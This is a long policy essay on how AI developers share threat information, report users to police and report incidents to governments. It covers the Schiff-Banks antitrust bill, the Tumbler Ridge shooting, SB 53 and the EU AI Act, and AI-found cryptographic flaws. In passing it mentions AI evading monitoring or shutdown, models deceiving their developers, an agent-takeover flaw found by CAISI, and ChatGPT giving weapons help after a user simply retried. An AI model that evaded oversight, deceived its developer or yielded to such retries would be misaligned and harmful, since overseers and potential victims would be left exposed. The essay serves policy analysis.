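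This protection could soon lapse. The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2025, but Congress has extended it to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House-passed defence bill would extend it through 2035. Thirty-five business associations urged negotiators in November to keep that provision, as *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also reports. Expiry would not make sharing indicators illegal, but companies would lose an explicit defence and have to rely on the 2014 statement and the general law.

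In 2000, the two agencies also published broader guidelines on how they assessed collaborations between competitors. These included a "safety zone" for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market, which would probably not have helped the largest AI developers. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, which did not change the law but left lawyers with less guidance to rely on. The agencies have asked for comments on a replacement, and several organisations, including the research institute RAND, asked them to address AI.

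A company can also describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it. According to Just Security, the answer often takes months, which is too slow when another developer needs to know about a jailbreak today. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, is more optimistic, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing procedures leave developers more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Both can be right, since a slow procedure may suit a standing agreement like the Forum's even if it is useless in an emergency.

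### The Schiff-Banks bill

On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff (Democrat) and Jim Banks (Republican) introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which would create an antitrust exemption for AI security. Representatives Bob Latta (Republican) and George Whitesides (Democrat) introduced it in the House. The exemption would cover companies that exchange information or assistance about certain risks, or that agree to delay or limit AI systems to reduce those risks.

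**The six covered risks.** The exemption applies only if the cooperation concerns the potential for AI to do one of the following:

- Be stolen, distilled, weaponised or developed by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by an entity that one of them owns, controls or directs, in a way that significantly threatens national security.
- Substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
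- Disrupt critical infrastructure badly enough to have a significant effect on security or public health.
- Substantially reduce people's ability to monitor, control or shut down the AI.
- Improve itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
- Be vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of the above, or that benefits one of the four countries.

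The bill leaves out much everyday misuse, so a developer that warned a competitor about fake dating apps or sexual abuse images would usually get no protection from it. This may matter little in practice, because such warnings already carry little legal risk, but cautious lawyers might infer from the omission that they are riskier.

Distillation is also a more complicated case than the bill's publicity suggests. DeepSeek and Moonshot are companies, so their American competitors might have to prove that the Chinese state owns, controls or directs them. The American developers could instead use the sixth category, because the bill counts systematic copying as unauthorised access, but they would then have to show a substantial risk, for example that the copied model could help someone make a weapon.

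The bill requires companies to cooperate "exclusively" to address a covered risk, which it defines to mean that no more than an insubstantial part of the action serves another purpose. This will be easy to show for a warning about someone seeking help with a virus. It will be harder for warnings about distillation, which also protect a company's sales. A court would have to decide whether the commercial benefit was a purpose of the cooperation or only a side effect.

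**Internal controls.** A company that receives information must use it for AI security and have reasonable controls to prevent other uses. It might share a warning with its investigators but not with its sales or product teams. The Forum's agreement already restricts members to a list of permitted uses, so they would probably not have to change much.

**Burden of proof.** The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company accused of breaking antitrust law must prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the exemption covers. This makes the exemption harder to abuse, but it would also give companies less certainty than the word "exemption" implies, because a competitor can still sue and may get to search years of internal messages for signs of another motive.

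**Prior notice of delays.** Before companies jointly delay or limit a model, they must tell the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in writing which risk they are addressing and how far the restriction goes. They can then proceed without waiting for approval or a reply, and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay. The department must keep the notice secret from the public. Secrecy makes sense if the notice describes a dangerous weakness, but customers and smaller competitors might never learn why a product has not appeared.

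The Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction against conduct that violates the antitrust laws if the companies fail to prove their defence. The court can also stop companies that had good motives if the Attorney General shows that their actions would probably increase AI security risks overall. Private parties can still sue over anything outside the exemption.

The bill also lists conduct that remains forbidden, including price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts. This list limits only the clause on sharing information, although a summary from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, presents it as a general safeguard. The clause on delays allows companies to agree on limits to the "use" of AI, so they could argue that it lets them jointly refuse a dangerous customer if they notify the department first. A price-fixing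 agreement would still fail the exclusive-purpose test. Congress could remove the doubt about boycotts by applying the list to both clauses.

Earlier drafts gave the government more power. Latta's June version, published as the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), required companies to notify the FTC as well as the Attorney General. Companies would have lost the exemption if either determined that they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably restricting competition. The July bill drops the FTC's role and leaves a court to judge the companies' motives. It also protects agreements to delay a model, whereas the June version protected only exchanges of information or assistance for coordinating a delay.

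### The bill's status in December 2026

The sponsors also tried to add the exemption to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for decades. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that Schiff and Banks submitted it as an amendment to the Senate's version on 13 July. The Senate ordered the amendment to lie on the table, which meant it was available for a later vote but not adopted. The next day, a Senate vote to begin debate on the bill failed, 50 to 46.

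In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that an unnamed source had told Bloomberg the exemption had become part of the defence bill. Two days later, Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, wrote that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption earlier in the year. Her wording suggests that the exemption's place in the bill was no longer certain.

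The final text was still unpublished in early December. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators expected to release it within days and had agreed to attach three measures on chip exports to China. As of 5 December, the antitrust exemption was not law, and nobody had publicly confirmed that it was in the package.

If the defence bill passes without the measure, the sponsors will have little time to pass it separately. The new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both houses, convenes on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Unpassed bills expire with the old Congress, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. The measure has House co-sponsors from both parties, five Republicans and four Democrats, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of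 2026* (2026).

### Whether developers need an exemption

Supporters say that legal uncertainty does harm even if most cooperation is legal. A researcher who finds a jailbreak may want to call someone at another company, but a cautious company lawyer sees little benefit in allowing the call and some risk of a lawsuit. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often name their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for not cooperating more. Small companies may give up sooner, since they have fewer lawyers to ask.

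Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, gave the best evidence for this in his testimony to Congress. He said that antitrust concerns had made members careful even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

His testimony shows that the companies' lawyers are cautious, but not that they are right about the law. Meserole also represents companies that would benefit from the exemption. Some other supporters aren't neutral either. Google has endorsed the bill, and the Law Reform Institute, whose staff wrote the Just Security article, advised its sponsors. That doesn't make their argument wrong, but it would be more convincing with evidence from a neutral source that lawyers had blocked useful warnings.

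Current and former enforcers are sceptical that an exemption is needed. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, argues that legitimate cooperation on safety doesn't require one "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, thinks existing laws already deal with dangerous and poorly tested products.

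The FTC's current chair, Andrew Ferguson, worries that large companies might use regulation and an antitrust exemption together to keep competitors out. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said in September. Smaller technology companies share this concern, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. A Republican president appointed Ferguson and a Democratic one appointed Khan and Kanter, so scepticism about an exemption does not follow party lines.

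Stanley Woodward, who now heads the Antitrust Division, has invited any frontier developer with a concern to come and discuss it, and pointed to the 2014 cybersecurity statement. The department is reportedly considering new guidance on AI safety, which could come much sooner than a law and might be enough to reassure companies about exchanging indicators. But guidance would not stop a private lawsuit, which is the main reason supporters still want Congress to act.

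Developers disagree about whether they need an antitrust waiver to cooperate on safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a narrow one. OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and did not see the need for a waiver. OpenAI's lawyers evidently consider at least some cooperation legally safe, which weakens the claim that developers can do nothing useful together without a waiver. But Lehane did not say what the companies were discussing, and a plan to exchange test results would need much less legal protection than a plan to delay models.

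The sceptics seem right that the law already allows companies to share information about misuse, but the supporters also seem right that companies are too cautious about doing so. A clear statement of what is allowed would address that caution. The Justice Department and FTC could model one on their 2014 cybersecurity statement, adding AI examples such as jailbreaks and accounts used for distillation. If companies still held back for fear of private lawsuits, Congress would have a good case for protecting such sharing by law, as it did for cybersecurity information in 2015.

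### Agreeing to slow development

The debate became more heated in September because it expanded beyond sharing information about threats to include slowing AI development. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging restraint in developing the most advanced systems, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported the idea. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown. President Trump dismissed fears that AI threatens human survival as "a hoax".

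Companies can share indicators without slowing anything down, so someone who opposes a joint slowdown can still support an exemption for sharing threat information. The Schiff-Banks bill makes it harder to support only one kind of cooperation because it covers both in a single exemption, although it requires notice only for delays.

Supporters of including joint delays argue that sharing information will not be enough against some threats. Suppose three developers have equally capable models, and two of them limit access for three months to stop foreign laboratories from copying their models. If the third releases its model to everyone, the laboratories can copy that one, and the other two developers will have lost customers while barely delaying the copying. A joint delay would solve this problem, but a shared list of suspicious accounts might not.

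Just Security gives another example, based on a June executive order that asks developers to give the government voluntary access to new models for 30 days before release. Several developers might be willing to allow more time for testing, but each could fear losing business if the others did not wait. An agreement between them would remove that fear and might give the government time to find a serious problem.

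Both examples describe a real difficulty, but the same agreement to delay could be very profitable. Customers would keep paying for older models, and each developer could worry less about a rival's next release. A security motive and a commercial one would lead to the same decision, so officials would have trouble telling from a written notice which one was behind it. The companies would also decide together how much delay the public needed, and antitrust law tries to prevent competitors from making that kind of decision.

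Congress could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring longer testing. Companies that obey the same legal deadline do not need an agreement with each other, and lawmakers could set the length of the delay in public. Ferguson's worry about moats would remain, since a small developer may struggle more than Google with a 90-day wait.

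## Deciding when to report a user to the police

Reporting a user to the police raises fewer competition problems than telling a rival company, but it can do the user far more harm. Another developer can only close an account, while the police can search a home or arrest someone, and a flagged conversation may be all they have to go on.

### What the law requires and allows

US companies must report child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, which passes the reports on to police, but they don't have to look for it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. A duty to report can work at that volume because the material is usually illegal no matter who has it, so the company doesn't have to predict what the user will do next.

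No general US law requires a company to report a user who talks about killing someone. The Stored Communications Act limits what online services can tell the government about their users' communications, but it makes an exception for emergencies. A company may choose to disclose the contents if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the disclosure cannot wait.

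Police can also ask the company for a user's data. Under its rules for government requests, OpenAI (2026) asks US authorities for a subpoena, court order or warrant before it discloses account details, and for a warrant or its equivalent before it discloses conversations. It normally tells the user first, unless the law forbids this or the warning could put someone in danger. In the first half of 2026 it received 620 government requests for account details, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests. These procedures are useful when the police already have a suspect, but they don't help identify a user whom nobody outside the company has noticed.

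In Europe, the main constraint is the General Data Protection Regulation, which requires companies to have a legal basis for sharing personal data. Protecting someone's life can be a legal basis, but the disclosure must be necessary for that purpose, and a vague remark about violence may not be enough. OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area through an Irish company. Except in emergencies, that company requires a judge's order from Irish police and generally expects foreign police to go through their governments. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, though it is unsettled how far this applies to chatbots.

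### The test for a referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) explains how the company decides whether to report someone on its own initiative. Staff who review flagged accounts pass a small share of cases to a deeper investigation, which assesses the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

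OpenAI does not require a user to have named a target, a method and a time before it reports them to the police. It does not define "imminent" as a number of days, and it judges credibility case by case, with help from mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. Its legal staff apparently make the final decision, as Brian Fishman, who leads OpenAI's policy on strategic risks, told a British public inquiry in 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*. The April policy has no separate test for countries where the police might abuse a referral.

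Threats to others and threats to oneself get different treatment. According to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI's 2025 policy was not to automatically refer users at risk of self-harm to the police, out of respect for their privacy.

Google and Anthropic have long reserved the right to make similar disclosures. Google's rules on government requests allow it to give information to an agency if it reasonably believes that doing so can prevent a death or serious physical harm. Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosures that the company considers necessary to protect someone's health or safety. Both policies permit disclosure but don't require it, and users can learn little from them about how specific or imminent a threat must be before the company acts.

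One case from Florida easily met OpenAI's test. Telegrafi's *Shkroi në ChatGPT planet për përdhunimin dhe vrasjen e ish-të dashurës* recounts that a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which gave two months of his chats to the local sheriff's office in May 2026. Officers arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking and making written threats to kill, among other charges, and received eight years' probation. He had named a victim and a deadline, and the woman could confirm that he had been harassing her, which is more evidence than investigators usually have.

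### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and brother at home. She then killed six people at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account because she was describing scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, and some urged the company to do so, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. Mother Jones (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, and the company banned the account without telling anyone.

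OpenAI gave its own explanation in a letter to Canada's AI minister after the shooting. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote that the company had not identified credible and imminent planning from what it could see in June 2025. OpenAI did not publish the conversations, so outsiders can't tell whether that reading was reasonable.

Soon after the ban, she began using a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for recognising returning users missed. The company found the account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), which draws on parts of her chat history, reports that in the months before the attack she repeatedly asked about building and using firearms, and discussed explosives, suicide and fantasies of mass shootings. ChatGPT refused some of her requests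 but helped with others, at least once after she simply tried again.

Most public criticism has been about the June 2025 decision, but the second account may have been the bigger missed opportunity. By then she was combining violent fantasies with practical questions about weapons. If OpenAI had connected this activity to the account it had already banned, it might have had grounds for a referral even under its old threshold. Nobody was reviewing the second account, so lowering the threshold would not have helped.

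It is also uncertain what the police would have done with a warning. They had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns. In July, Western Standard's *BC NDP government retains counsel to pursue legal action against OpenAI* noted open questions about the police's earlier dealings with the family, including over firearms, and a coroner's inquest was still to come. Warning signs also appeared on the messaging platform Discord. In October the FBI arrested an alleged conspirator who, according to the criminal complaint, had talked with the shooter there daily and given her advice and money. The accused has pleaded not guilty.

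O'Leary wrote to the minister that OpenAI had made its criteria for referring users to police more flexible, and that it would now refer the account it banned in June 2025. Some of the changes to the referral rules had begun months before the letter. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds at which the automated system raises an alarm. She did not mention any review of accounts banned under the old rules, although that would seem an obvious way to look for someone like the shooter.

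OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police. *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) reports that the province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". In the autumn, OpenAI restricted the practical information about weapons that teenagers can get from ChatGPT, even when they show no sign of violent intent. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* also reports that the company will publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and an update every six months.

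Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026 (Parliament of Canada, *Safe Social Media Act*, 2026). It would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and to have protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence. The bill was still not law in late September (CityNews, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026). British Columbia also wanted the federal government to amend the Criminal Code, but the justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applies to technology companies as it does to others.

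The province and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in California on 21 September, alleging that the company should have told the police. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, points out that no court has ever applied such a duty to an AI company. Therapists in California have had one since 1976, when the state's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. But a therapist has met the patient and can ask what they meant, whereas an investigator at OpenAI may have only a transcript and an email address. The suit's future became less certain when the province changed government. In CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026), the outgoing attorney general called on the incoming premier to confirm that he would continue it.

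### An example with 1,000 accounts

In this invented example, a developer's software flags 1,000 accounts for violent talk, and five of the users intend to hurt someone. The others are writing thrillers, venting about a manager or arguing about the news. The developer can report all 1,000, or it can have people review the accounts first and report the 40 that look most dangerous. Those 40 include four of the five users who intend to hurt someone.

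| | Refer all 1,000 | Refer 40 after review |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats referred | 5 | 4 |
| Real threats missed | 0 | 1 |
| People wrongly referred | 995 | 36 |
| Share of referrals that are real threats | 0.5% | 10% |

Human review prevents 959 people from being wrongly reported to the police, but it misses one person who goes on to attack someone. Even after review, nine out of ten people reported are harmless.

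Some readers may accept 959 mistaken reports to prevent one terrible attack, but the table assumes that the police can investigate every referral. If they have time for only 200, reporting all 1,000 people would leave more dangerous people unexamined than reporting 40. Choosing 200 of the 1,000 at random, the police would reach one of the five real threats on average. With 40 referrals, they could check them all and reach four.

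Police may also reach an attacker and still fail to prevent the attack. If they prevent half of the attacks they hear about and have unlimited time, referring all 1,000 prevents 2.5 attacks on average, and referring 40 prevents two.

The developer could set the threshold anywhere between 40 and 1,000 referrals. If the reviewers had been somewhat less strict and had referred 100 people, including the fifth real threat, they would have made 95 wrongful referrals, 59 more than before, and gained one more chance to prevent an attack. Many people would think this a good trade. But the developer can't know beforehand whether the fifth threat is among the next 60 accounts or the remaining 900.

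Nobody outside OpenAI has the figures needed to judge its threshold for reporting users to the police. The company made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, or over two a day, but Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. Outsiders would also need to know how many accounts its staff reviewed and how many of the referrals the police found to be justified.

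### How low should the threshold be?

The best argument for a lower threshold is that a rule requiring a target, a method and a date will miss people who plan violence but do not tell the chatbot all three. The developer may also be the only one who knows about the plan. In June 2025 some OpenAI staff thought the company should tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge account, and OpenAI now agrees that its rule was too strict.

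Privacy advocates object to a lower threshold because of its effect on other users. The Epoch Times article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that a company can find dangerous conversations only by scrutinising a vast number of lawful ones, and that people will then avoid subjects such as terrorism, crime or their own mental health. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* (2026), which introduces an interview with Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, also cautions that automatic reporting is more complicated than it sounds.

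The objection to scanning is weaker against OpenAI, which already scans conversations. Changing the threshold for referrals would affect how many people's private conversations reach the police, not how much its software scans. The police may keep those conversations for years and use them for other purposes. A user who learns this may well stop confiding in the chatbot. The developer would then lose its warning of any attack that user was planning, and a user frightened by their own thoughts would lose a place to talk about them.

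A police visit can itself endanger someone in a mental health crisis. In 2020 an officer in New Brunswick shot and killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman, during a wellness check that someone close to her had requested. Clinicians can often try other things before calling the police, such as seeing a patient again sooner or involving the family. Developers have begun to build weaker versions of these options. OpenAI can notify parents who have linked their account to their teenager's, and in April it was planning to let adults name a trusted contact. Telling a relative may be better than telling the police when the user seems desperate but not dangerous to others, but it would be a bad choice if the user is threatening that relative.

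The risk of abuse depends heavily on the country. Some of the users Anthropic banned in 2026 were working for police or intelligence services that track dissidents. If a developer automatically reported violent talk about a president to the local police, a critic could go to prison for a joke. OpenAI weighs human rights before it answers a foreign government's request for data, and it would make sense to apply the same test to its own referrals. Policing is unequal in democracies too, so the same mistaken referral may lead to a polite conversation for one person and a raid for another.

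A further objection is that police would receive too many reports, though companies can overstate this. A YouTube executive told the Southport Inquiry, which is examining the murder of three girls in England in 2024, that British authorities would be "inundated" if the site reported all the hate speech it removes. LBC's *Police would be 'inundated' if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears* describes the inquiry's barrister as unconvinced. Hate speech is a far larger category than signs of a planned attack, so its volume is of little help in deciding where to set a threshold for reporting threats. The inquiry's earlier findings are more relevant, because more referrals would not have solved the problem they describe. Others had referred the Southport attacker three times to Prevent, the British counter-terrorism programme, and the inquiry concluded that the authorities could and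 should have stopped him.

These objections are strong reasons not to report every violent conversation, but they do not justify the threshold OpenAI used in June 2025. Its revised approach, in which experts consider the whole pattern without waiting for a complete plan, seems better. Outsiders still have to rely on the company's account of how well it works. Bruno (2026) argues in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* that the public can't tell whether a safety system works if nobody can examine its threshold. An independent reviewer with confidential access could check a sample of OpenAI's decisions, including cases like the one in June 2025, when staff disagreed and the company decided not to call the police.

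## Reporting to governments and warning the public

OpenAI explained its handling of the Tumbler Ridge account to Canada's AI minister only after the shooting. Several laws now require frontier developers to tell a government about serious incidents within days. But these laws mostly concern disasters, and few known cases of misuse would qualify, so governments still learn about most misuse only if a developer chooses to tell them.

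### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, which people often conflate. Suppose a gang is using an AI model to attack water companies. Information sharing goes on all the time. Developers, researchers and officials tell each other what they know about such gangs so that everyone can prepare. Incident reporting happens after an attack that meets a set definition. The developer formally notifies an authority by a deadline, usually because the law requires it, so that officials know what is going wrong across the industry. Incident response happens during the attack. The developer cuts off the gang's accounts, the water company isolates its pumps, and both work to repair the damage.

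Problems arise when a government expects one kind of disclosure to serve the purpose of another. For example, if telling a competitor about a jailbreak could trigger a legal duty to report it, developers would probably share less.

A government could also require companies to report every warning sign, but companies would then report anything doubtful to protect themselves, and officials might miss serious cases among thousands of trivial ones. Child-safety reporting has already had this problem, when Amazon sent NCMEC a mass of mistaken reports.

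Short deadlines can produce unreliable reports. A developer may know within three days that an attacker used its model, but not how the attacker got past the safeguards. The Forum wants deadlines that leave time for analysis. Another solution is to require a brief first notice and a fuller report later, as the EU's code of practice for AI developers does.

A duty to report also does not give anyone the means to respond. Reports required by California go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which has long experience with wildfires and earthquakes but cannot close an account or retrain a classifier.

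The Forum's advice is sensible, but its members are the companies that would have to file the reports, so they benefit from narrow definitions. The Forum would leave near misses to voluntary sharing, so officials would depend on companies to disclose their own embarrassing failures.

### Who must report what

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
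| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for most other harm |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | "Critical safety incidents" | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger |
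| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers, from January 2027 | Much the same events as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

The AI Act itself requires only that providers report "without undue delay". The specific deadlines come from the code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. Illinois legislators have also passed a frontier-model safety bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

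California's law covers four kinds of event. Three of them involve a model escaping its developer's control, deceiving its developer, or having its weights stolen or altered, and two of those count only if someone is hurt or killed. The fourth, harm from a "catastrophic risk", is most likely to cover a user's misuse. It requires a single incident involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done something the law specifies, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

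Few known cases come close to SB 53's reporting threshold. The extortionist who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations did serious harm, but nothing suggests the damage reached a billion dollars, and a person directed the campaign. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people, but OpenAI would have had no duty under SB 53 to report her even if she had lived in California. The 24-hour rule would not have applied either, because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents.

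The EU's definition is much broader, since one death is enough and the AI system can have contributed indirectly. If a chatbot helped someone in France get a gun and that person then killed a classmate, the developer would probably have to report the death within 10 days of learning of its model's role. Large data thefts are harder to classify, but they might count if they seriously harm property or violate EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Lawyers may also dispute whether a crime committed with a properly working model is an "incident".

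These laws generally do not require developers to report misuse that a safeguard stops in time. For example, Anthropic would not have had to report the virologists whose requests its classifier blocked. The laws will rarely require reports of romance scams or propaganda campaigns either.

The public will see little of what companies report. California exempts the reports from its public records law and plans to publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

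### The FRONTIER Act

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, after publishing a broader draft called the Great American AI Act. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of rules, so it would probably displace much of what the states require. Incident reports would go to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would also license independent auditors (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

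*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill would give developers 72 hours to report, down from 15 days in the earlier draft, and that three of its four triggers do not require harm to have occurred. The bill could therefore cover some near misses that California's law does not.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in a House committee. Like the Schiff-Banks antitrust bill, it will expire if this Congress does not pass it. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, has proposed a separate duty to report incidents, security breaches and dangerous capabilities to the Secretary of Commerce, according to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*.

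### Voluntary channels in the United States

For now, the federal government relies mainly on cooperation. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government early access to new models and tells three departments to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws.

The White House launched the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on 14 July (K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026)). The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Treasury runs it with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, and that suppliers of open-source software take part. Under the order, which McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* quotes, the clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which ones to fix first and help distribute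 the fixes.

Coordination could save a lot of work. If a bank, a cloud company and a federal agency all have AI models scan the same free software library, its two or three volunteer maintainers may receive the same report three times. Checking and fixing flaws was already the bottleneck for Project Glasswing.

A central list of unfixed flaws would also be very valuable to a thief. Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* notes that the order gave a consulting role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government systems but also breaks into foreign ones, so it may sometimes prefer that a flaw stay unfixed. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, wrote two weeks after the launch that key questions about the initiative remained unanswered.

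Gold Eagle deals with software flaws, so it would be little help to a developer that wants to warn officials about a gang. The government can also learn about a model's abilities by testing it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2025, OpenAI gave CAISI early access to an agent that could operate a computer. CAISI found a way for an attacker to take over the agent's session about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. This kind of testing works well when it finds a specific fault that the developer can fix quickly. It is less clear what should happen when a test reveals a dangerous ability that also helps make the model useful.

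The government has also gone beyond voluntary arrangements, using export controls in June to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likens the dealings between the NSA and the developers to a secret regulatory regime. The article, which interstice (2026) copied to LessWrong, reports that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. If this is right, officials have made decisions about releases that nobody outside can examine or appeal.

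### The cryptography findings

Those dealings concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. In 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found weaknesses in some cryptographic methods. The companies faced a harder decision than they would with an ordinary software flaw, because the maker of the software can often fix it in days. Replacing a cryptographic method means changing browsers, bank systems and hardware around the world, which usually takes years.

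In July Anthropic had published two less serious attacks. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and one on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publishing them carried little risk.

Two more sets of findings became public in the autumn, and many people confused them.

| | Lattice results | Undisclosed weaknesses |
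|---|---|---|
| Who made the discovery | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What it affects | Newer methods meant to resist quantum computers, so far only in theory | Some of the cryptography that now protects the internet |
| Who heard first | Outside cryptographers and the US government | The US government |
| What became public | Four papers, on 30 November | A general warning, on 2 December |
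| What the companies kept back | Apparently little | The methods and exact dates of discovery |

Lattices are the mathematical structures behind two new US encryption standards. Anthropic shared its draft on the lattice results with several outside cryptographers on 16 November, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It*. The cryptographers needed time because a correct proof does not by itself show whether anyone's data is at risk. They concluded that the attack described in the draft would take far too much computation to break the standards in practice.

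Rumours spread before Anthropic published. On 26 November, Nature asked whether AI had cracked internet encryption. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, someone who had been briefed on the main paper posted a hash of its title, and others had worked out the title by the next morning. By then people were speculating that AI had broken RSA-2048, a very widely used encryption method, though as far as these papers showed, it had not.

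The mathematician Elliot Glazer blamed the secrecy, which he thought had caused unnecessary panic over a result that threatened nobody. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, blamed the commentators who would not wait, and noted that the reviewers had accidentally encouraged the rumours by putting up a website that promised a statement. Two weeks seems a reasonable time to check such a result, but once the rumours had started, a short public note on what the reviewers had and had not yet established would probably have done more good than silence. Eurasia Review recommends dated notes of this kind, which also tell people whether they need to do anything.

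The second set of findings, about undisclosed weaknesses, was more serious. In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that they had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They also said that they had restricted access to the findings, had tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. VandeHei reports that the private discussions had been going on since the summer and also involved Google to a lesser extent.

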